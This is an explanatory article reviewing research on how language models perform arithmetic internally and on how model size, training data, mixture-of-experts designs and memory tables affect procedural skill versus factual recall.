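Llama 3 represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer to 226 − 68 in one step, without writing down digits or carries. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigated how it does this, and also studied Pythia and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters.

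To find which parts of a model affected its answer, the researchers mainly ran it on one problem, replaced some of its internal values with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to account for most correct answers. A neuron here is a unit that becomes active for certain inputs and then makes certain output tokens more or less probable.

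Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of simple rule. One neuron became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule fits many answers, but together they can favour 158 over all the others. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

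To check that the rules caused the correct answers, they switched off the neurons one type at a time. On problems that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities largely intact.

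Arithmetic of this kind is partly recall, because the model has memorized many rules, each with gaps and exceptions, though not every sum. A person who knows how to carry can add any two numbers, but these rules work only when enough of them strongly favor the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems a model got wrong matched more of its rule neurons, on average, than those it got right. The model got them wrong because those neurons gave the correct answer too little support.

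Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules in Pythia-6.9B accumulated gradually during training and already produced most of the model's correct answers at the earliest stage examined. This fits the idea that a skill can build up slowly before exact match scores show it. But the study followed only one model through training and did not compare how the rules develop in models of different sizes. The researchers also caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

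Another line of research examines how models represent the numbers themselves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the representation of a number a as a combination of a itself and pairs of waves:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a number's position on a circle, and counting up by T goes once around it. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 48 + 76, 48 is at 0.8 of a turn on the circle with T = 10, and 76 is at 0.6. Together they make 1.4 turns, which ends at 0.4 and gives a last digit of 4. On the circle with T = 100, 0.48 + 0.76 = 1.24, so the last two digits are 24. Combined with a rough estimate that the total is a little over 100, this gives 124.

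The circles with small T make the result more reliable. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart when T = 10 but only 3.6 degrees apart when T = 100, where a small error can turn 24 into 25. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found a similar split in the models it covers, where some layers use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and others use fast waves to determine remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that these waves play a part, but argue that the rules also rely on other features.

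Errors in multiplication provide indirect evidence for separate components. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a wrong digit chosen at random. The model may have kept the T = 2 component while losing the exact digit. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in models from Meta and Google, so models probably don't all multiply in the same way.

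### Carries that depend on later digits

People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. Models normally write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out the first digit before writing the others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) uses two sums to illustrate the difficulty. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so a carry depends on the units. A model using a shortcut that looks only one column ahead has to guess whether there is a carry, and it has a 50% chance of getting the first digit wrong.

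Wen and colleagues (2026), whose model Bolton and colleagues describe, express the same problem as a formula. For any column, they divide the digit sum one place to the right by 10, the next by 100 and so on, then add the results. Rounding this total down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, the total is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40, which is well above 1. For 147 + 255, it is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. A slight error in the model's estimate could push this below 1, and the model would then write 3 instead of 4. On ten-digit additions, Wen and colleagues found that errors were concentrated where the total was close to a whole number.

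The same kind of error appears in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on addition with numbers of 1 to 100 digits, using 100 sums at each length and asking for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model that couldn't run code, and most of these models made errors even at 20 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were what the researchers call close carries, where a model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

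Close carry errors seem to occur independently, each with some probability p, so a model gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. This is the compounding formula again, but it counts only close carries instead of all the digits. In random sums, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10. A model that got 5% of the carries in these columns wrong and made no other errors would answer about 60% of 50-digit sums correctly.

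Multiplication is harder to analyse, because carries build up over several partial products. Bolton and colleagues found lower accuracy on products with more carries, but Wen's formula predicted the errors in two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line would.

### How models split and store numbers

A tokenizer splits a long number into tokens before the model processes it. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Grouping from the right would give 1, 234 and 567, the way people write it with commas. When groups start from the left, the place value of each group depends on how many digits follow it.

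The answer may not line up with the numbers in the question either. In 765432 + 345678, both numbers split into two groups of three digits. The answer, 1111110, has one more digit and splits into 111, 111 and 0, so none of its groups matches the sum of the groups above it.

In *Tokenization counts* (2024), putting commas into the numbers forced an OpenAI model to group digits from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% without changing the model's weights. Someone comparing two model families could easily attribute a 22-point gap to size or data when it comes from the tokenizer.

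Grouping also affected the models that Bie and colleagues tested. GPT-5 groups digits in threes and was more accurate on long numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Many of its errors came from misaligning the two numbers, as if one had been shifted sideways. The shift was most often three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and usually one digit for Google's Gemini and Gemma models. Misaligned numbers and close carries together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

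Using one token per digit reduces what a model has to learn. There are a million possible pairs of three-digit groups to add, but only 100 pairs of single digits, or 200 counting whether there is a carry. Models also do better with numbers that are common in their training text, which suggests that they partly rely on stored results. Using one token per digit should weaken this advantage, because single digits are all roughly equally common, as Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*

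Yuan and colleagues believe single-digit tokens help explain why Meta's LLaMA and Galactica did better than other models in their comparison. On 401 arithmetic expressions, the 30-billion-parameter versions scored 30.2% and 45.1%, while an OPT model of the same size scored 16.0%. Galactica had also trained on a great deal of scientific text with formulas, which may also have helped. Single-digit tokens may improve arithmetic, but they don't guarantee good results. GPT-J, which uses multi-digit tokens, scored 27.2% with 6 billion parameters, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA at 22.0%. Gemma 4 uses single-digit tokens, but the small version that Bolton and colleagues tested got only 28.8% of multiplications right.

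### Larger models that do no better

Results from Yuan and colleagues' test also include an early example of a stall. The test covered multiplication, powers, logarithms and trigonometry as well as sums. Galactica scored 34.4% at 6.7 billion parameters and 45.1% at both 30 billion and 120 billion. LLaMA rose from 22.0% at 7 billion to 30.2% at 30 billion, then slipped to 28.4% at 65 billion. Yuan and colleagues suggested that 30 billion parameters might be enough for arithmetic.

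That suggestion was too strong even for the models of 2023. With 401 questions, the standard error of a score near 30% is about 2.3 points, so LLaMA's small decline may be noise. OPT kept improving, from 16.0% at 30 billion parameters to 21.7% at 175 billion. The results do show that other factors could matter more than size. The largest LLaMA scored 28.4% with the best prompt and 4.7% with the worst. Three OpenAI models that Yuan and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters scored 21.7%, 42.9% and 56.6% after different kinds of training.

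In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, a much larger comparison, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found stalls in newer models. They tested 53 models on 14 tasks, including adding, multiplying and sorting lists of numbers and finding their median. The table shows average accuracy for two model families from Alibaba.

| Parameters (billions) | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 21.3% | 50.0% |
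| 1.5 or 1.7 | 43.0% | 70.2% |
| 3 or 4 | 45.8% | 81.9% |
| 7 or 8 | 61.4% | 82.1% |
| 14 | 63.7% | 86.5% |
| 32 | 72.9% | 84.1% |
| 72 | 74.9% | Not tested |

Qwen3's accuracy rose by 39 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 0.6 and 4 billion, but by only 2.5 points per tenfold increase between 4 and 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points below the 14-billion one. That gap is smaller than the variation Srivastava and colleagues report for either model, so it is weak evidence that the larger model is worse at arithmetic. The larger model also followed the required answer format less often (93% of the time, compared with 99% for the smaller one), which may have lowered its score.

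The flattening after 4 billion parameters is clearer than the decline. It may be specific to the Qwen3 family and its training, since Qwen2.5 kept improving over the same range and Llama 3.1 rose from 48.8% at 8 billion to 75.4% at 70 billion. Qwen3 wrote about 3,000 tokens per answer, roughly ten times as many as Qwen2.5, so its smaller models could work through each problem at much greater length. Averaging over 14 tasks can also hide a jump on one of them.

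In a 2026 test by Bolton and colleagues, a smaller model did better than a larger one when neither had room to write out intermediate steps. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit problems to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers, and limited each answer to ten tokens.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 56.4% |
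| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | About 2 (active) | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 25.0% |

The test had enough problems that sampling noise can't explain the 4.4-point gap between the two Qwen3.5 models. But each model was trained only once, so the gap could reflect luck in training as well as differences in method. The test is also a weak measure of hard multiplication, because more than half of the problems used only one- and two-digit numbers. On problems with two three-digit numbers, the 2-billion-parameter model got only 26.5% right.

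Specialized training can also matter more than size. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned step-by-step methods for the four basic operations. It reached more than 80% accuracy on problems outside its training examples and beat several larger models. Its number of parameters stayed fixed, but it mastered addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division.

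## Does knowledge need more parameters while procedural skill needs more data?

With a fixed amount of training compute, the best model for recalling facts is larger and trained on less text than the best model for writing code. Experiments with mixture-of-experts models suggest that mathematics word problems behave more like code than like trivia. But extra text also improves recall, sometimes more than it improves mathematics, so the contrast is about how to divide limited compute between parameters and text.

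### Splitting a fixed budget

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling a model's parameter count on a fixed compute budget means halving its training text. A budget of 6 × 10^18 operations can train a model with 40 million parameters on 25 billion tokens, one with 200 million on 5 billion, or one with 1 billion on 1 billion. The losses of such models usually form a U when plotted against model size, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The compute-optimal size is at the bottom of the U.

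The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues shows why that size could differ between skills. If C is the compute budget, replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the lowest loss gives:

N* = (αA / βB)^(1/(α + β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α + β))

Suppose a skill had the corrected Chinchilla constants, except that A, which sets the penalty for having few parameters, was doubled. The best model for that skill would be 2.6 times as large and would train on about a seventh as many tokens per parameter.

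Roberts and colleagues looked for such differences between knowledge and code. They used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each budget they measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets, nine for knowledge and ten for code. The knowledge datasets came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the 33 MMLU subjects they had kept, and SQuAD, a reading test that they used without its passages. A formula like the one above fitted these losses poorly, so they fitted a separate parabola for each dataset and budget and took its lowest point as the best model size.

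Roberts and colleagues compared each best size with the one that the Llama 3 developers' scaling law recommends for general text. The best size was larger than recommended for every knowledge dataset and smaller, with more text, for every code dataset. For knowledge, the difference was greatest at the small compute budgets. They formed their hypothesis on nine of the datasets and then confirmed it on the other ten, which makes a chance pattern less likely. For one code dataset, SWE-bench, the best size at the two smallest budgets was so small that it fell outside the range of models they had trained, and they left that dataset out of the averages.

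### Does the training text explain the difference?

About 58% of the training text was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Code might therefore need more training tokens simply because a model must be trained on a lot of text to get enough code.

To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. They trained 16 models on each mix, all at the smallest budget. When a skill's share of the text grew, its best model size grew too, so the training mix does explain part of the difference. But when the two skills had equal shares, knowledge still favoured larger models, and its best size also rose faster as its share increased. The two best sizes coincided only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material. (On the datasets held back for confirmation, the ratio was 2.7.)

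Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. Their results for different programming languages fit this idea, as the best model size was larger on tests that covered many languages than on tests of Python alone, perhaps because the details of a rarely used language are more like rare facts. They regard this as tentative because they did not choose their datasets to test it.

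Developers use validation text to pick a model's size, and their choice of text can favour one skill over another. Roberts and colleagues compared three sets of validation text, two from the web and one from a code collection. The recommended sizes differed by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. None of the three sets balanced knowledge and code. As the training mix changed, loss on the web texts rose and fell with loss on knowledge questions, while loss on the code collection rose and fell with loss on code.

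A 30% error in size probably does little harm on average. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best model for 6 × 10^18 operations has about 200 million parameters and a predicted loss of 3.03, and a model 30% larger has a predicted loss only 0.005 higher. The effect on a single skill could be greater, but Roberts and colleagues report the best sizes, not how much accuracy a developer would lose by missing them.

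Their study also can't settle the question about arithmetic. They used code as a proxy for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, and they included no arithmetic tests. They measured loss, which can fall without any gain in accuracy. They varied the training mix only at the smallest budget, because doing so at all nine budgets would have required well over 1,000 more models.

### Adding weights without adding computation

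In the models Roberts and colleagues trained, more parameters also meant more computation per token. Mixture-of-experts models separate the two. In each layer, a small router picks a few blocks of weights, called experts, to process each token. Adding experts gives the model more weights for storing information, with almost no change in the computation per token.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued that extra experts help memorization much more than reasoning. They began with two proofs about single-layer transformers.

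In the first proof, the model must determine from a list of links between points whether a path of two links leads from a given start to a given end. Attention condenses the list into a set of numbers whose size depends on the model's width, and the experts receive only those numbers. If the set is too small to hold the necessary information, adding experts can't recover it. A dense model can solve the problem if its width equals the number of points. A dense layer of width m has roughly m² parameters, so a model with K experts and the same total has a width of only m/√K. With enough experts, it becomes too narrow to solve the problem.

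The second proof concerns memorizing n random inputs with arbitrary yes-or-no labels. A dense model needs roughly n parameters, by the same counting argument as for unrelated facts, and uses all of them on every input. With K experts, each expert has to memorize only about n/K of the inputs, so a model of width m has about n/K + Km active parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, that is about 20,000, compared with about a million for the dense model.

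Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. The memorization task was a phone book with between 100,000 and 3 million entries, each a five-letter name and an eight-digit number. They measured the largest phone book for which a model could recall at least 90% of the numbers exactly. This capacity depended on total parameters, even when a model used only 2 of its 64 experts for each token. One model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

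The reasoning task was to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. The models trained on a million examples and then had to solve new ones. Accuracy here depended mainly on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

They found a similar contrast in language models trained on about 65 billion tokens. On five tests of world knowledge, including TriviaQA, accuracy depended on the total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. On tests of common sense and mathematics, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. The larger mixture-of-experts models also had a wider gap in accuracy between mathematics problems from their training text and similar new ones, which suggests that they had memorized more of the solutions.

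In these comparisons, the dense model does far more computation per token than the mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters, so they don't show that experts are useless for reasoning. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared the two types with equal computation. They trained a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion, both with 3.8 billion active parameters and 262 billion training tokens. The dense model scored 33.0% on TriviaQA and the mixture-of-experts model scored 48.8%. The gap was wider on GSM8K's word problems, at 35.5% against 58.4%. Weights that are inactive for a given token can therefore help a great deal with multi-step arithmetic.

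### How many experts are too many?

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, looked for the point at which adding experts stops helping. Their 16-layer models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 active for each token. They trained every model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

Adding experts and changing nothing else always lowered training loss and raised TriviaQA accuracy. On GSM8K, the loss on the correct answers fell only up to a certain number of experts and then rose. Accuracy similarly rose and then fell. The same happened on GSM-Plus, a set of altered versions of the GSM8K problems.

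Two other patterns suggest that computation per token matters for the word problems:

- Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token scored higher on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, accuracy followed training loss closely, however many experts a model used.
- Among models with few active parameters, having more experts in total helped on every test. Among those with many active parameters, it still helped on TriviaQA, but the word problems favoured models with fewer experts in total.

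The first of these patterns is hard to reconcile with *Mixture of Parrots*, in which Jelassi and colleagues report that dense and mixture-of-experts models do about equally well on reasoning when they have the same perplexity on new text. Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of computation more directly, because they varied the number of experts per token, whereas Jelassi and colleagues always used two.

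Nakamura and colleagues also express their results as training tokens per total parameter. GSM8K accuracy peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model with about 6 billion total parameters. TriviaQA accuracy kept rising as the ratio fell. But every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio only restates model size, and the experiments can't show whether the largest models had too many parameters or too little text. Nakamura and colleagues accept that with more text, the best number of experts for reasoning might be higher. Cheng and colleagues' model had only about 10 tokens per parameter and still far outscored the dense model, which had 64.

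Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the models could recover the lost accuracy after training. They had each model answer every GSM8K question 128 times and took the most common answer. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. The size of the decline depended on computation per token. As the number of attempts grew, the decline gradually shrank for models that used eight experts per token and grew for those that used two.

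Training on questions like those in the test didn't cause the pattern. When Nakamura and colleagues removed GSM8K's practice questions and imitations of them from the training text, the base models showed the same decline, although the trend changed somewhat after reinforcement learning. When they trained models mostly on Python code, two tests of writing short programs, HumanEval and MBPP, gave the same result as the word problems.

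### More text also improves recall

One of their additional runs fits poorly with the simple claim that knowledge needs parameters and reasoning needs data. In that run, they trained a model with 16 experts per layer on a trillion tokens, eight times the usual amount.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
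| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

TriviaQA accuracy almost doubled with no change in parameter count, while GSM8K accuracy rose by only 4.5 points. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the extra text, most of which was general web pages. Their list of sources supports this, since mathematics made up about 26% of the shorter run and only about 7% of the longer one. The longer run therefore had eight times as many tokens but only about twice as much mathematics.

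The gain in trivia is consistent with the experiments with invented biographies, in which models stored about twice as much per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact as after 100. A model can have too few exposures to learn more facts long before it runs out of capacity to store them. With a fixed amount of compute, adding parameters may still improve recall more than training longer, but a developer with more compute should expect longer training to help as well. For mathematics, the amount of relevant text probably matters more than the total number of tokens.

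### When do extra parameters make reasoning worse?

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that models could be too large for a task that combines stored facts with simple rules. They call this implicit reasoning because the model has to answer without writing out any steps.

The training data consisted of facts in three parts, such as "Washington, is the capital of, the USA". Wang and colleagues left out some facts that could be deduced from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. They tested each model on 1,000 of the missing facts, with ten options per question. In the main experiments, they replaced all the names with random numbers so that the models couldn't use the meanings of words.

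They trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on artificial sets of facts and on one real set of 310,116 facts about 14,505 people, places and other things. Larger models always fitted the training facts better, but the loss on the missing facts fell with size up to a point and then rose.

This U-shape appeared only after prolonged training. In most of the experiments with artificial data, the models trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each, or about 100 passes through a set of 100,000 facts. A large model can lower its training loss by memorizing every fact separately, but prolonged memorizing seems to damage its ability to deduce new facts. Wang and colleagues show that larger models could match the best result if training stopped early enough. Their "optimal" size is therefore the smallest that can reach the best result, and larger models aren't inherently worse at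 the task.

What determines that size? Wang and colleagues propose a measure called graph search entropy, where the graph is the network formed by all the facts:

H = number of entities × (log λ + H_r)

In a random walk between entities (people, places and things) along the facts that connect them, log λ measures how unpredictable the next entity is, and H_r measures how unpredictable the type of link is. The optimal model size rose roughly linearly with the measure containing these terms, which explained 85% of the variance. It increased by about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The line fitted to artificial data also predicted the result for the real dataset well.

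The figure of 0.008 measures the unpredictability of a random walk, while the 2 bits per parameter found for stored biographies measures the content of stored facts. Because the two figures measure different things, the ratio between them doesn't mean that reasoning takes 250 times as much room as recall.

In the experiments with artificial data, the optimal model size rose with the number of facts, entities or types of link, but hardly changed when the number of rules rose from 5 to 50. This suggests that the models used most of their parameters to store facts, and that even this reasoning task needed a larger model mainly because there was more to remember. Wang and colleagues caution that their results don't apply directly to models trained on ordinary text.

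Even in small experiments, extra parameters don't always do harm. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) covers multi-step problems that include subtraction, again without written working. Test loss improved between the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and the next size up, then stayed level up to 1.5 billion parameters.

The declines reported by Wang and colleagues and by Nakamura and colleagues both came from adding parameters without adding text. Doing so isn't enough on its own to cause a decline, since GPT-3's accuracy in addition rose with size even though every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger GPT-3 models also did more computation per token, and all the models saw most of their text only once or a few times.

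### Giving a model a separate memory for facts

If facts mostly need storage, a small model should be able to retrieve them from a large memory of stored weights, using only a few of those weights at a time. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Apple, described in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, then divided each topic into 16 narrower ones, and so on. Each topic has its own block of weights. For each question, the system finds the closest topic at each level and adds the blocks for those topics to a small base model.

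A memory block changes only when the model trains on a document about that block's topic. Text about football can't overwrite what the chemistry block has stored, which should help the model keep rare facts. The smallest version has a base model with 160 million parameters and a memory with 4.6 billion, and it fetches only 18 million of the memory parameters per question.

Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic block of the same size, which the model could use for any question, to check that relevant memories mattered and not just the extra weights. The table shows average accuracy with each kind of block. The specific-knowledge tests include TriviaQA, Natural Questions and school science. The common-knowledge tests mostly involve reading a passage or working out what a pronoun refers to.

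| Base model | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Fetching the relevant blocks raised scores on specific knowledge by 3.6 to 4.6 points and on common knowledge by less than one point. This is good evidence that facts can be stored separately from more general language skills. The effect was strongest for rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time without a memory and 83% with one. For the 410-million-parameter model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory cut accuracy on all the elements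 from 70% to 20%.

None of these tests involved calculation, so they don't show how a memory affects arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University did include mathematics in their tests. Their design, Engram, uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a large table. If the text has just mentioned "Alexander the Great", the table supplies weights associated with that phrase. How much the model uses them depends on the context. Each lookup takes the same small amount of computation, however large the table is.

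The first model was a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters. The second had 17 fewer of the 72 optional experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The third had a table of 18.5 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same text and had 3.8 billion active parameters.

| Test | Experts only (26.7 billion) | With table (26.7 billion) | Larger table (39.5 billion) |
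|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

Reasoning and mathematics gained at least as much from the table as TriviaQA and PopQA did, although a table that only stored facts should have helped most on those two. The gains on GSM8K are small, and with 1,319 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. But the whole pattern is unlikely to be noise, because the gain on BBH was larger and the gain on MATH was similar.

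Cheng and colleagues think that the table frees the model's early layers for other work. An ordinary model takes several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person, while a model with the table can look this up almost at once. They found that the fifth layer of the model with the table represented names much as about the twelfth layer did in the model without it. This evidence is indirect, because similar representations don't prove that the model used the saved layers for reasoning.

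With its table switched off after training, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. Some of the damage may be general disruption, since the model had never trained without its table, but the small loss in reading suggests that disruption can't explain most of the drop in trivia. Cheng and colleagues don't report the effect on mathematics, because they considered results on mixed tasks too noisy.

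In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, loss was lowest when the lookup table held 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters and the experts held the rest. With about 60% in the table, the model was no better than one without a table. A lookup table can therefore do part of the experts' work, but when it takes too large a share of the parameters, the model loses computation it needs.

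## Can a small modern model match a large one on procedure and on facts?

A small modern model can match a large one on some procedural tests. In June 2026, a model with 3 billion parameters did about as well on competition mathematics as models more than 200 times its size. Recall of obscure facts has not improved similarly, and a model released in 2026 recalls hardly more of them than one of the same size from 2023. Size still helps with reasoning, at least among models with similar training, so reasoning and recall differ in how much they depend on size.

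### Capability per parameter

To measure how much developers had improved models of a given size, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to get the same test score. A 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

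They did not train reference models of every size, so they estimated the effective size in three steps:

1. They trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a formula for how the loss on test answers falls with parameters and training tokens.
2. Most of these models scored no better than guessing, so they couldn't show how loss relates to accuracy. For that, the researchers used stronger open models and fitted an S-shaped curve.
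3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to a parameter count. This last step assumes a reference model with 1 trillion training tokens.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, using MMLU, the BBH reasoning tasks, the MATH competition problems and two programming tests. The highest density achieved so far grew exponentially:

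ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + constant

At a rate of 0.007 per day, the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched Mistral-7B, released 127 days earlier, with about a third of the parameters. The trend would predict 41% for that interval. A later estimate, which Li uses, puts the halving time at about 3.5 months, so the parameters needed would fall tenfold in just under a year.

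Density also rises when a developer trains a model on more text, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, however many the other model had. If loss on the tests behaved like loss on general text, the corrected Chinchilla formula could give an estimate of the effect. By that formula, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 19-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would then be 2.7, a rise that takes almost five months on the trend, without any improvement in method.

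The largest reference model had only 800 million parameters, so the effective sizes of most well-known models are extrapolations. The researchers also had a stake in high density. They took the reference models' training text from MiniCPM-3-4B, and Tsinghua University lists the MiniCPM series among the high-density models the same team has released.

The trend can't continue at this rate for long. Three years of doubling every 3.5 months would cut the parameters needed more than a thousandfold. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, which is only a tenfold reduction.

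Four of the five tests behind the Densing Law mainly measure reasoning, mathematics or programming, and the fifth, MMLU, tests both knowledge and procedure, so the law provides little evidence about factual recall.

### Recall of obscure facts

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes test recall directly. The set has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Many ask when an institution was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

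Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, or into the seventh tier if none did. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the seven tiers.

| Tier | Model that defines it | Parameters | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
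|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not disclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | | 2.2 |

The gains come from data on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Nearly all can answer the easiest questions and hardly any can answer the hardest, so size makes the most difference in the middle tiers. Overall accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, and a linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of size explains 91% of the variance. The fit predicts about 38% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model and 54% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

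The choice of the six models used to define the tiers largely determined that slope. By construction, Qwen2.5 0.5B answers the first tier and fails the other six, for a score of about 14%, while Kimi K2.5 answers five tiers, for about 71%. That is 57 points over a 2,000-fold range of sizes, or 17 points per tenfold increase. The close fit of dozens of other models to the same line is more informative.

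For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy, and active parameters explained 41%. This agrees with the controlled experiments on such models, in which recall tracked total parameters. The gap probably overstates how much better total parameters predict accuracy, because active parameter counts cover a narrower range, which lowers the share of variance they can explain.

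Li then tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = constant + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

Here c is the monthly gain at a fixed size. If the Densing Law applied to these facts, c would be about 1.3 points. The fitted value was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

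This rules out improvement on obscure facts at anything like the rate the Densing Law implies, but not slower improvement. At the top of the interval, models would gain 4 points a year, about what they would gain from a 1.8-fold increase in parameters. The law implies a yearly gain equivalent to nearly an 11-fold increase.

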